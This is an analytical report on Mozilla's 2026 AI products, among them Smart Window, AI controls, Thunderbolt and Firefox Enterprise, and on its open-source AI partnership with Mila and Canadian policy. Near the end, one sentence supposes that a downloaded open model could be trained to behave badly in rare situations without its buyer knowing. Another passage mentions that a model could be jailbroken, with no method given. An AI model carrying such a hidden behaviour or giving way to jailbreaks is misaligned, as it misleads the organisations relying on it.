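In November 2025 Mozilla announced AI Window, later renamed Smart Window. Mozilla planned it as a third kind of Firefox window, alongside the classic and private ones, with a built-in assistant. Ajit Varma, who runs product development for Firefox, promised that people would never have "AI forced into your browsing experience", according to eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback*.

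Many of Firefox's most committed users were unhappy about its AI features. The blog Taggart Tech called the response on Mozilla's forums "universally negative", but acknowledged that people who post there are a biased sample. In December Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive of Mozilla Corporation and wrote that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser", which made the critics angrier. He also promised that AI would "always be a choice", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026).

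Mozilla's answer was a panel called AI controls, which arrived with Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026. At launch it covered five features, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*:

- translation of web pages
- descriptions of images in PDF files
- suggestions for grouping tabs
- previews that summarise a link before the user opens it
- a sidebar for outside chatbots

Users can manage each feature separately or turn on a master switch, "Block AI enhancements", which blocks all five and any generative AI that Mozilla adds later. The switch also stops pop-ups that advertise AI features, and it stays on after updates. Users who block everything can still turn a single feature back on, such as translation, according to Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch*. The switch also blocks Smart Window, which was added later.

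The rest of the browser works as before. The switch does not affect websites, so a person who turns it on will still see Google's AI summaries above search results and can still open ChatGPT in a tab.

This was a real concession, since few software companies let people refuse features that don't exist yet. But the switch treats very different features alike. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*, translation and image descriptions run on small models inside the user's computer and send no page content to Mozilla. The sidebar, however, connects people to services such as ChatGPT. The panel labels which features work on the device, as Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) notes, so a careful user can block only the others.

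The switch also doesn't address the objection that Mozilla should spend its time on something else. A reviewer for the Linux news site OMG! Ubuntu (2026), who tried Smart Window in March, doubted that AI would reverse years of falling market share and called it "copying someone else's homework". Mozilla does not appear to have published how many people use the master switch, a figure that would show whether the revolt extended far beyond its forums.

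### What happens to a question

Mozilla began gradually rolling out Smart Window in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150, and in France with Firefox 155 in September. It works only on computers and requires a Mozilla account. Its assistant can summarise a page, compare products in different tabs, find a page the user saw last week, and group or close tabs, according to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*.

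Suppose a Firefox user asks which of the hotels they looked at last week offered free breakfast. A small model on the computer first classifies the question as one for the assistant or an ordinary web search. If it chooses the assistant, Firefox searches the page titles and addresses in the browsing history, opens the likely hotel pages in the background and adds the relevant text to the question. It sends the question and added text to a Mozilla server, which forwards them to the company running the language model. That company receives Mozilla's IP address instead of the user's.

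If the model needs newer information, Mozilla sends a query to Exa, its search partner. If the small model classifies the question as a web search, Firefox instead sends it to the user's search engine, possibly after rewording it to suit the user's interests. The table is based on Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* and its help pages.

| Data | Where it goes | How long it stays there |
|---|---|---|
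| The question, with relevant pages and interests | Mozilla's server, then the model provider | Neither keeps it by default |
| Queries for newer information | Exa, through Mozilla | The notice gives no period, but Mozilla removes personal identifiers |
| Browsing history and chats used to work out interests | Mozilla's server | Until processing ends |
| Saved chats and the list of interests | The user's computer | Until the user deletes them; interests can also expire |

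Smart Window can't read passwords, payment details or anything from a private window. These protections are better than most people get when they paste a web page into a chatbot, but they depend on Mozilla and the model providers keeping their promises, because the text leaves the user's computer. Hiding the user's IP address also helps little if the page contains their name, as an email or a bank statement would.

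Early users were not very impressed by the answers. The OMG! Ubuntu reviewer asked the assistant about OMG! Ubuntu and mostly got a reworded version of Google's results page, plus confident guesses. Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, asked who had written the page on the screen, and the assistant got it wrong. Both trials were informal, and Mozilla has since added Exa.

In September the assistant could not fill in forms, click buttons or buy anything. Mozilla has started to loosen these limits. Firefox 159, released in October, lets Smart Window watch a web page and report when a price drops or a product is back in stock, according to Schäfer's *Mozilla Firefox 159*. Mozilla's October roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, also includes form filling. This will make Smart Window more useful, but handling names, addresses and dates of birth requires more trust than summarising articles.

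### What Smart Window remembers

Smart Window stores the interests it works out as "memories", short notes such as "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine" that Firefox adds to a question when they seem relevant. Firefox updates them after the user has visited 30 new pages, for example, or sent ten new messages. Mozilla uses filters to help keep out sensitive subjects such as health and money. Users can see which memories shaped an answer, delete any of them and ask for the answer again without them.

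Deleting browsing history does not delete the Smart Window memories based on it. Mozilla's help page *Memories in Smart Window* explains this clearly, but many people clear their history to erase what the browser has stored about them, and they are unlikely to read the page first.

When the OMG! Ubuntu reviewer opened the list of memories in March, it already included activity from months before the reviewer switched on Smart Window. Mozilla had not disclosed beforehand that Firefox would use this older history. It called this an error and said it would limit memories to what people did after opting in.

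Mozilla does not seem to have done that. According to the help page for the later public test, Firefox may create the first memories from up to 60 days of earlier browsing, or 3,000 items if it reaches that limit first. The set-up screens let people choose what Firefox could learn from, but a reviewer for It's FOSS found the boxes for chats and browsing already ticked. The time limit and the choice at set-up both help, but a box that is already ticked is a weak form of consent for a browser that Mozilla sells on privacy.

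### Choosing a model

People choose a model the first time they use Smart Window and can change it later. Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* describes the three original models, one of which has since changed.

| Label | Model at first | Maker | Weights | After September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | Closed | Still offered |
| Flexible | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | Open | Still offered |
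| Personalized | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Open | Replaced by Mistral Small 4 |

This gives users more choice than a browser tied to one company's assistant, but Mozilla weakened that choice by putting labels ahead of the models' names. The It's FOSS reviewer picked the personalised option without noticing that it came from OpenAI and had to change it in the settings. A user on Mozilla Connect, the company's feedback forum, complained about having to change a setting to see the models' names. Many people would choose differently if they knew the options came from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Mozilla recommends the "Flexible" option, which uses a model from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, to anyone without a preference.

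A fourth option, for people who know how to set it up, is to connect Smart Window to a model from OpenRouter or one running on their own computer, as Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* describes. Questions then go to that model without passing through Mozilla's server. Using a local model is the closest Firefox comes to "owners, not renters", though Mozilla warns that the assistant may not work properly. By default, Mozilla's server also still processes the history used to create memories.

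### The Mistral partnership

Mozilla and Mistral announced their partnership on 16 September 2026. Mistral provides its open-weight model Mistral Small 4 and has agreed not to retain any data from Smart Window. It also tunes its models on regional languages and dialects. Mozilla puts the model in its browser and adds support for French. The partnership gives Mistral, which mostly sells to businesses, access to consumers. Mistral expects Smart Window to reach Britain and Germany before the end of the year, while Mozilla has promised only to expand to more European countries.

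Neither company mentioned a payment in its announcement, and Mistral did not become the default. Mistral wrote that its models now power Smart Window, which is true only for people who select them. The arrangement therefore looks very different from Mozilla's search deal with Google. If AI companies later offered money to be the default in Smart Window, Mozilla would face the same conflict between income and user choice that it already faces in search.

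In *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*, Rudra (2026) reported that the new model replaced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. This gave an independent company a Smart Window slot that had belonged to one of Mozilla's two named opponents. It did not make Smart Window more open, because gpt-oss-120B also has open weights and Google's model, the only closed one of the original three, stayed. Mozilla did gain a European supplier, which reduces its dependence on American and Chinese ones.

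Mozilla had already chosen a Mistral model on technical grounds in 2025, for a feature that summarises a web page when someone shakes an iPhone. According to Mozilla's *Under the hood*, it compared models on quality, speed, cost and openness, and wanted one that was fully open source but "had to settle for open weights". This suggests that few suitable models are fully open source.

### Who pays for the answers

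Smart Window is free, so Mozilla limits how much each person can use it per day. If ten million people each asked five questions a day, and Firefox sent 5,000 tokens with each (about the length of a long article), the total would be 250 billion tokens a day. At Mistral's list price of $0.15 per million input tokens, Mozilla would pay roughly $37,500 a day, or almost $14 million a year, before the cost of the answers. If 145 million people used it that much, the bill would be about $200 million a year, more than Mozilla's entire $130 million AI budget for 2026.

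Mozilla probably pays less than the list price, and most people would ask fewer questions. But each user in this example costs about $1.37 a year, while search royalties bring in about $2.50 a year for each Firefox user. A question the assistant answers may also replace a search that would have earned money. So the more successful Smart Window becomes, the more Mozilla needs another way to pay for it, such as a subscription, advertising or payments from AI companies. Advertising and payments from AI companies would both put pressure on the independence Mozilla is offering. In its strategy paper, Mozilla set out to "innovate on monetization", but Smart Window has no obvious source of income yet.

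### Working with the opponents

Firefox's chatbot sidebar still offers OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, along with Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. Mozilla listed such integrations among its 2025 achievements in its annual report. People use each chatbot under its maker's terms. Mozilla does not let sidebar chatbots access open tabs or browsing history, so they get much less information than the models in Smart Window.

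Anthropic has also helped make Firefox more secure. In early 2026 it spent two weeks searching Firefox's code with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 security holes, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla fixed most of them in Firefox 148, which also let people turn AI off. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 testing whether Claude could turn such holes into working attacks, and Claude succeeded in only two cases. Mozilla later received early access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 holes that this model had found.

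These results are impressive because experts had already spent two decades looking for security flaws in Firefox. They benefit all its users, including those who have blocked its AI features. They also support Krikorian's view that the most capable closed models are worth renting for the hardest work. A browser maker could hardly refuse such help, since attackers will eventually have models that are just as good.

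But using Mythos to find security holes makes Mozilla dependent on Anthropic, a company it is trying to challenge. Anthropic chose who could use the model early, and access can stop suddenly, as it did when the American government suspended it in June. If finding holes before attackers do requires the best closed model, Mozilla will need good relations with whichever lab has it. An open model with similar skill would remove that dependence, but attackers could use it too.

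Mozilla defends the sidebar by arguing that a browser should be a place where AI companies compete. Firefox has long treated search engines the same way, and removing ChatGPT would mostly annoy the people who use it. But Firefox's success won't necessarily take anything away from OpenAI. If most Firefox users choose ChatGPT in the sidebar, the market will be as concentrated as before, even though Mozilla will have protected their freedom to choose. Mozilla could show whether that is happening by publishing how often people choose each chatbot and each Smart Window model, but it does not appear to have done so.

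### Thunderbolt and Firefox Enterprise

Mozilla has also begun selling software that gives organisations control over their AI. In April 2026, MZLA Technologies, the company behind Thunderbird, introduced Thunderbolt, an open source AI client in which employees type questions and receive answers. An organisation can run Thunderbolt on its own servers and connect it to the open or closed models it prefers. Thunderbolt also works with Haystack, a toolkit from the German company deepset that lets a model draw on an organisation's own documents.

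A hospital could use Thunderbolt with an open-weight model on its own machines, so patients' details would not have to leave the building. Its staff would get something like ChatGPT, and the hospital would control the model, the data and the software. This is much closer to ownership than Smart Window, whose built-in models all run elsewhere. But the hospital would need its own technical staff and hardware, which many hospitals would rather pay someone else to provide.

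Thunderbolt gives MZLA a candidate for the flagship AI product that Mozilla wants from each of its operating organisations by 2028. Thunderbird may not bring in many customers, because its users are mostly individuals. Mozilla's annual report is inconsistent about their number, giving about 20 million monthly users in one part and more than 20 million daily users in another. The monthly figure is safer to use.

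Firefox Enterprise followed on 12 October 2026. It combines the ordinary browser with a management console that an organisation can host itself. The IT department can use the console to set browser rules, restrict where data may go and control how employees use AI. For example, an employer could let staff use an approved assistant but stop them from pasting customer records into any other. Firefox Enterprise works with a company's existing login and security systems, according to Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* (2026).

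Mozilla aims the product mainly at European institutions that want to depend less on a few foreign suppliers. Its best argument is that Firefox's engine, Gecko, does not come from Google or Apple. Enzor-DeMeo said in the French announcement that choice is an illusion "if all your options rest on the same underlying technology." Mozilla is American too, but it can argue that a dispute with Washington would not leave a European ministry without a browser, because the console runs on the customer's machines and anyone may copy Firefox's code. The ministry would still need someone to supply security updates.

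Mozilla says thousands of organisations already use Firefox, so it has potential customers, and sales to them would bring in money that doesn't depend on search. But three Mozilla companies are now trying to sell to the same cautious buyers. Mozilla.ai offers Otari to control which models an organisation's applications can reach, MZLA offers Thunderbolt for talking to models, and Mozilla Corporation offers Firefox Enterprise for controlling AI in the browser. The products could work well together, and a bank, for example, might prefer to buy them as a set. If Mozilla sells them separately, the bank will have to work out how they fit together, which is the problem with open AI that Krikorian complained about in January.

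### The end of Solo

While Mozilla was adding these products, it gave up Solo, an older AI tool that let people without technical skills create websites hosted by Mozilla. According to OpenNET's *Mozilla сворачивает проект Solo* (2026), Solo had been running since 2024 and had about 54,000 users when Mozilla decided that the service and its hosting would end on 30 November 2026. Users had to download their data and move their sites elsewhere before then.

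Closing Solo may well have been sensible. General-purpose AI agents can now build a simple website in minutes, and Solo had only 54,000 users, compared with Firefox's 200 million. An organisation that describes itself as slow should probably abandon weak products sooner. But Solo's customers, mostly small businesses and individuals, lost the service that kept their sites online because Mozilla had other priorities, though they could take their content with them. Smart Window's users are in a similar position, since Mozilla can remove a model or close the service whenever it likes. Thunderbolt's customers are better protected, because they can keep running the software on their own servers even if Mozilla loses interest in it.

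## The Mila partnership and Canadian government support

An organisation that installs Thunderbolt still has to choose a model, find hardware and get everything to work together. Since March 2026 Mozilla has been working on that problem with Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, and in September the Canadian government said it would support them. The project is Mozilla's most direct attempt to supply sovereign AI, and it addresses something small organisations lack. However, Mozilla and Mila do not seem to have released any software yet, and the government had not decided how much to pay when the project was launched.

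### The March agreement

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio founded Mila in 1993. It is now a joint effort of several Quebec universities, with more than 1,500 affiliated researchers. Mozilla called its agreement with Mila its first partnership with a major AI research lab. Mozilla contributed an initial C$1 million and its engineers' time to the first research project, according to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*. Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, hoped the collaboration would last several years.

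Mila is much stronger in research than in products. According to an analysis cited by Hemmadi, it accounted for 0.67% of the top papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, compared with 2.82% for Google and 0.2% for Anthropic. Anthropic's low share shows that such counts are a poor measure of who can build a good product.

Surman lives near Toronto, and about a fifth of Mozilla's 1,200 staff work in Canada. In April he called on Canadian governments, pension funds and venture capitalists to invest in open source AI.

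### Memory that moves with the user

The first project is about memory. A chatbot becomes more useful as it gathers information about a person's preferences and work, but someone who moves to another chatbot has to start again, which Pisano told Hemmadi was "a big cost". any-llm doesn't remove this lock-in, because a developer who uses it to switch models still leaves behind whatever the old service stored.

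An AI assistant's memory can in principle be moved to another assistant because most of it is stored outside the model, in notes or past chats that the service adds to new questions. Smart Window works this way. For example, an accountant's AI assistant might have noted over a year that the accountant works in French, has 40 restaurants as clients and likes figures in tables. If the accountant controlled those notes and other assistants could read the format, a new assistant could use them on its first day.

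Privacy makes this harder. A year of notes is a detailed profile, so the accountant needs a way to share the preference for tables with an assistant without revealing clients' names. Any mistakes in the notes would also carry over, and a new model might interpret the notes differently.

The biggest obstacle is probably commercial. ChatGPT users could move their memories to another assistant only if OpenAI let them export them in a usable form, and OpenAI has little reason to make leaving easy. Open assistants are more likely to adopt a shared format first, and Mozilla could start with Smart Window. Mila and Mozilla do not appear to have released a memory tool or given a date for one.

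### Who is paying for the September initiative

Mila and Mozilla announced a much broader project on 17 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. They want to offer a ready-to-use AI package that a small business, hospital, charity or government can run privately. Mila leads the technical work. Mozilla contributes expertise and an initial $5 million, and Hypertec, a Montreal computing company, is adding $1 million in the first year. Hypertec's money is for early Canadian installations on its own hardware and is partly a way to find customers.

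*Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that both sums are in Canadian dollars, though Mozilla's announcement didn't name a currency. At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, Mozilla's C$5 million is worth roughly US$3.6 million. With the C$1 million from March, Mozilla has committed about US$4.3 million to its work with Mila. That is around 3% of its planned AI spending for 2026, but nearly twice what it gave in grants in 2024.

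The Canadian government offered funding but had not settled on a sum at the launch. Mozilla wrote only that Ottawa had "announced its support". Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told reporters that the funding was "in the tens of millions" but declined to give a final number. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* that Pisano had confirmed Mila was still negotiating.

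Ottawa has put Mila in charge of the open source part of Canada's national AI strategy, and the funding is meant to support all of that work, not just the Mozilla project. The Mozilla project could receive most of the money or only a small share. Neither Mila nor the government appears to have announced a final amount since.

### An open standard and a working system

Mila and Mozilla are building an open standard and a system that follows it. They will publish the standard as a set of interface contracts, each of which specifies how one part of a system communicates with another, including which requests the part must accept and what it must send back. The maker of each part can decide how it works inside.

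A contract for document search, for example, might require every search tool to accept a question and an employee's identity, then return the passages that the employee may read, with the name of each source. A company could then replace one search tool with another without rewriting the rest of its system. If the model, the memory and the software that checks for unsafe answers each had a contract, the company could replace them in the same way.

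The working system is a reference implementation. An organisation could install it on its own machines, or on any it rents, and connect the models and data it wants to use. It would include access controls from the start. Between March and September, Mila and Mozilla designed the architecture, chose open source components for each layer and tested whether the system worked from end to end.

This is a good response to O'Reilly's point that modular software beat integrated products on the early web. A charity could install the whole package without thinking about its parts, and a developer could replace any part that wasn't good enough. In *Canada joins the movement to make AI more open source* (Hemmadi, 2026), Surman says open models are already "capable enough" but people lack a way to get a whole system running with one click or command.

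But a published contract becomes a standard only when other people build to it. Developers already have the Model Context Protocol for connecting tools, and many providers copy OpenAI's API. Mila and Mozilla will have a much better chance of setting a standard if they reuse these where they are suitable than if they ask everyone to learn something new. A good early sign would be someone else building a system whose parts work with theirs.

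Mozilla also has products that do some of the same work. Thunderbolt with Haystack can already answer questions using an organisation's documents, and Otari controls access to models. Mozilla does not appear to have explained how these fit into the new package. If the Canadian project develops separate versions, they will compete with Mozilla's existing products.

### A small manufacturer's private assistant

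Mozilla gives the example of a small manufacturer that sets up an assistant for its employees. The assistant could search manuals, procedures and old project files, help write reports, answer technical questions and help the software team with code.

Suppose a technician asks why a metal press keeps stopping with fault code 31. The system first checks who is asking and which files they may see. It then searches those files and finds a page in the press's manual and a repair report from two years ago. It adds both to the question and sends everything to a model running on the company's own server, so none of the text has to leave the building. The model suggests checking a pressure sensor, and the technician can open the two documents to see whether the advice is right.

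If a better model comes out a year later, the company can replace the first one and keep its documents, permissions and search tool. The package should greatly reduce the initial work, but the manufacturer would probably have to pay a local IT firm to maintain the server.

Mozilla also promises lower costs, because a company running a model on its own hardware would not pay a provider for every request. The saving depends on how heavily employees use the model. If 50 employees each ask 20 questions a day, and each question with its documents takes 5,000 tokens, they will use 110 million tokens in a month of 22 working days. A closed model at $5 per million tokens would cost $550 for that month. An Nvidia B200 chip bought for $45,000 and used for four years would cost about $940 a month, before electricity, maintenance and the rest of the server.

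Programmers could change the result, because coding agents read large amounts of text. Five programmers each using 10 million tokens a day would add $5,500 a month to the closed model's bill, which would make buying the chip look worthwhile. A manufacturer that only wants to search its manuals has a better reason to own its AI if those manuals contain trade secrets.

### When Washington cut off Anthropic's models

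The suspension of Mythos showed governments another reason to want AI they can run themselves. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after receiving an export control directive from the US government, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using them, "whether inside or outside the United States", as The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic believed the government had acted after learning that people could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards.

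*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned off both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Companies that had tested Mythos early, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to a preview version after the US order, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Two weeks after the order, the US government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to some "trusted" American companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

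ENISA's loss of access to a security tool is strong evidence for Surman's argument. The agency belongs to a group of countries that are mostly American allies, and a decision in Washington still cut off its access. A government that runs its tax office or hospitals on a rented AI model has to take that risk seriously.

An open model would have been only a partial substitute, though. Sovereign AI could have kept an agency's ordinary work going, but no open model was known to match Mythos at finding security holes, which was the reason to rent it.

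### Canadian and European policy

Canada had already decided to support open source AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). That was eight days before the order against Anthropic. In February, Canada and Germany had launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, partly to improve access to the chips and systems that AI needs, according to BetaKit's *Global AI leaders on the agenda at ALL IN 2026* (2026).

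The strategy warned that the AI market was "rapidly consolidating around a small number of proprietary systems". It promised to lead an international effort to develop open source AI and set up a shared library of tools for small businesses and nonprofits. The package from Mila and Mozilla could become a large part of that library.

The strategy was vague about how to do this. Jaxson Khan, who runs the consultancy Aperture AI, told Hemmadi that the open source section needed "more specificity" about its goals. Other sections had clear commitments, such as a C$500 million growth fund and an increase in funded research chairs from 143 to nearly 200. Mila was put in charge of the work in September, but what it had to achieve was still unspecified.

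Ottawa could help the project more by using its software than by paying for its development. In its strategy, the government promises every post-secondary student access to a trusted AI agent, but it hasn't decided which agents to offer or when. Surman wants them to be open source. If Ottawa chose the Mila package, the project would gain very many users, and other developers would have a reason to support its standard. Surman has an obvious interest in that outcome, but a government that wants to depend less on American suppliers should at least consider it.

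The EU took a similar step in June, releasing a technology sovereignty package that includes a strategy for open source start-ups and development. Surman says the EU committed to supporting open alternatives throughout the AI stack and writing procurement guidelines that favour open source. Britain announced an Open Source Builder's Fund and is providing computing power to people who make open source AI tools.

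These programmes could share the cost of work that no country wants to fund alone. Marc Etienne Ouimette, a consultant who previously led AI policy at Amazon Web Services, suggested that governments divide up the gaps in the open source stack. Otherwise, each country might pay for its own version of the same popular tools. Common interface contracts would make the work easier to divide, because teams in different countries could build separate parts that fit together.

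### How independent the system would be

A Canadian company could run the Mila package on its own server and still depend on foreign technology, because many of the strongest open models come from China. According to McLauchlan, Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company that sells legal information, released an internal model in August trained from Alibaba's Qwen. If a company that large starts from a Chinese model, many smaller ones will too.

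Canada has an alternative in Cohere, a Toronto company that has released powerful models openly, and Mistral is opening an office in Montreal. With interface contracts, a company could start with Qwen and switch to a Cohere or Mistral model later, though the results might be worse.

Chips are harder to replace, because no interface contract can give Canada its own supply. In *Canada Goes All In on AI*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Pounds celebrates a "fully sovereign AI factory" that the Canadian telecoms company TELUS opened in Rimouski, Quebec. But Nvidia designed the centre's AI chips, and Hypertec also builds its servers around processors from American companies.

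Even so, this dependence is much less dangerous than renting a closed model. Alibaba can't turn off the copy of Qwen that Thomson Reuters downloaded, and Nvidia's chips don't normally stop working when Washington changes its export rules. A cutoff would affect new models and replacement chips, so the owner would have months or years to find another supplier.

A downloaded model also carries risks, because its developer may have trained it to avoid certain subjects or to behave badly in rare situations, and a buyer who can't see the training data may not find out. Running the model on a private server protects the company's documents but doesn't make the answers trustworthy. "Sovereign" is therefore too strong a word for most of these systems, though they do give their owners more control and more time to react, which is still valuable.

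### The budget next to other public programmes

The money from Mozilla and Hypertec is small even by the standards of Canadian AI policy. The table uses figures from McLauchlan and Hemmadi, from the Government of Canada (2026) on the regional programme, and from Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, on the federal investment in Cohere.

| Programme | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Memory research at Mila | Mozilla | C$1 million |
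| Open source AI package | Mozilla and Hypertec | C$6 million |
| National AI literacy programme | Federal government | C$13 million |
| Mila's research, announced in February | Quebec | C$36 million |
| Mila's open source work | Federal government | "Tens of millions", not final in September |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | Federal government | C$200 million |
| Growth fund for expanding companies | Federal government | C$500 million |
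| Investment in Cohere | Federal government | C$1.6 billion |

The Canadian government's investment in Cohere is more than 260 times what Mozilla and Hypertec are putting into the package. Because it is not a grant, the government may get some of the money back, but it has not disclosed the terms. Cohere mainly serves large companies in regulated industries, so it doesn't compete much with a package for charities and small businesses. Its open models could run inside the package.

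C$6 million would pay about 30 engineers for a year at C$200,000 each. That is a reasonable budget for writing a standard and assembling existing open source software, which costs far less than training a large model. It is a less convincing budget for supporting hospitals and governments, which need security updates for many years after launch.

Federal money could pay for that support. If Mila received C$30 million from Ottawa and spent half of it on the package, the government would be contributing three times as much as Mozilla, and the project's future would depend more on Canadian politics than on Mozilla's reserves. Mozilla would still have helped start something useful with a small investment, which is how it hopes the whole alliance will work.

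### Progress since September

Mila and Mozilla said in September that they expected to publish working technical standards within six months, or by about mid-March 2027. They do not appear to have published the standards or the reference implementation yet, but they still have more than three months left.

In late November, Mila's news page had no post-launch announcement about the project. It listed a new agreement with Inria, France's national institute for digital science, and one with the German AI research centre DFKI from two days before the launch. Both institutes would be useful partners in an international standard, but neither appears to have joined the project.

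## What counts as open, and whether openness makes AI safer

Mila and Mozilla call their package open source AI, but many organisations that install it will probably run models whose developers published the weights and little else. People disagree about whether such models count as open source, and Mozilla has been trying to clarify the terms since early 2024. Mozilla also argues that openness makes AI safer by letting outsiders inspect and repair it, but they can inspect only what a developer publishes. People who want to do harm can also use published weights.

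### A framework with no pass mark

Surman presented a framework for openness on Mozilla's blog on 20 August 2026. The framework comes from *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Camille François and others that had recently come out in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science journal. François works at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics (IGP). The other authors include Surman, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and people from Current AI, the Open Source Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to the IGP's *Openness as Antidote*.

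The framework was older than the announcement suggested. It grew out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia held in February 2024 for more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version that May. Its authors work for organisations ranging from Meta to small nonprofits, but their opinions vary less. Surman describes them as people who have spent years arguing for open approaches.

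The 2024 version divides an AI system into these parts:

| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | Text the model learns from, examples of preferred answers, test questions |
| Code | Programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it |
| Weights | The finished model and copies saved during training |
| Product | The user interface, standing instructions to the model, records of use |
| Infrastructure | Chips, storage and the software that operates them |

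Each part can also have documentation, a licence and safeguards. A developer can release any of this more or less openly. For example, a laboratory might let anyone download the weights, show the training data only to approved researchers and keep the training code secret. The framework provides terms for describing such a mixture, but it has no score and, by design, no list of what a system needs to count as open.

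They had a good reason for this, because people want openness for different purposes. The 2024 paper lists 15 possible benefits. A company that wants to leave its supplier may need only the weights, while a researcher looking for the source of a bias also needs the training data.

The authors ask developers to say precisely which parts they have released, and suggest that they explain why they withheld the rest. They want governments to distinguish between the parts instead of treating all open AI alike, and to judge safety by the whole system, including where people use it and which safeguards surround the model. This approach would have helped in the summer of 2026, when Washington was debating a ban on open models that differed greatly in what their developers had disclosed. But the framework also suits companies, because it sets no threshold that a release could fail to meet.

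### The Open Source Initiative's stricter test

The Open Source Initiative sets a threshold in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The developer therefore has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to weights on their own, so a company that publishes only the weights can't call them "open source weights" under the definition.

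The role of data caused the most discussion. Developers must share any training data they can legally pass on. If the data is public or for sale, they must say where to get it. If they can't share it at all, as with patients' records, they must describe it in detail. Some people wanted every system to come with all its data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of fields such as medicine. Companies that publish weights but keep their data secret had reason to object that the rules require too much, and Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* expected Meta to resist them. The compromise is sensible, although a description of a hospital's records isn't enough to check them for errors.

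Mozilla endorsed the definition. Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, welcomed the data requirement because many supposedly open source models did not meet it, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024). The framework and the definition share some origins. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative co-wrote the 2024 paper, and Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* notes that the definition drew on Mozilla's analysis of the AI stack. People can use the framework to describe a release and the definition to decide whether it is open source.

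Mozilla's own use of the term "open source" is harder to defend. After endorsing a definition that excludes weights-only releases, it titled a report that is mostly about such releases *The State of Open Source AI*. Mozilla does say in the report that open weights are not the same as open source. In August 2026 it examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" the Open Source Initiative requires. Next to this finding, Mozilla printed the ten criteria of the Initiative's older definition, which is for ordinary software and doesn't cover training data. This looks like a simple mix-up, and it doesn't change the finding.

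The finding applies to only sixteen well-known releases. When volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition in 2024, several models passed, including the Allen Institute's OLMo. Meta's Llama 2 failed, as did Mixtral, from Mozilla's later partner Mistral. For the most popular models, licences are a smaller obstacle to meeting the definition than data. Five of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have licences that the Open Source Initiative approves.

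David Siegel (2026), a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, argues that the leading "open" developers release the code to run their models but withhold the data and code used to build them. He thinks transparency about how models are built matters most and is disappearing fastest.

### GLM-5.3 and Apertus

Two recent models show how much "open" releases can differ. The Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has 753 billion weights and scored about the same as Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Apertus is the Swiss public model that Krikorian praises in Mozilla's report. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the first version.

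| Part | GLM-5.3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published after a delay for safety tests | Published, with copies saved during training |
| Training data | Not disclosed | Public sources, with scripts to rebuild the collection |
| Training code | Method described, but full code apparently not published | Published |
| Tests | Scores published | Scores and test programs published |
| Licence | MIT for the previous version | Apache 2.0 |
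| Open Source AI Definition | Fails | Probably passes |

The Open Source Initiative doesn't certify individual systems, so the last row is a judgement. GLM-5.3 fails because its data is closed, whatever its licence. Under Mozilla's framework, it has open weights, partial documentation and closed data, which is more informative than "fails". Almost every part of Apertus is open, and its developers also published the standing instructions they wrote for its chatbot.

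They also trained it only on openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when using copies of the web made before the owners objected. The first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The larger of its two models has 70 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.3.

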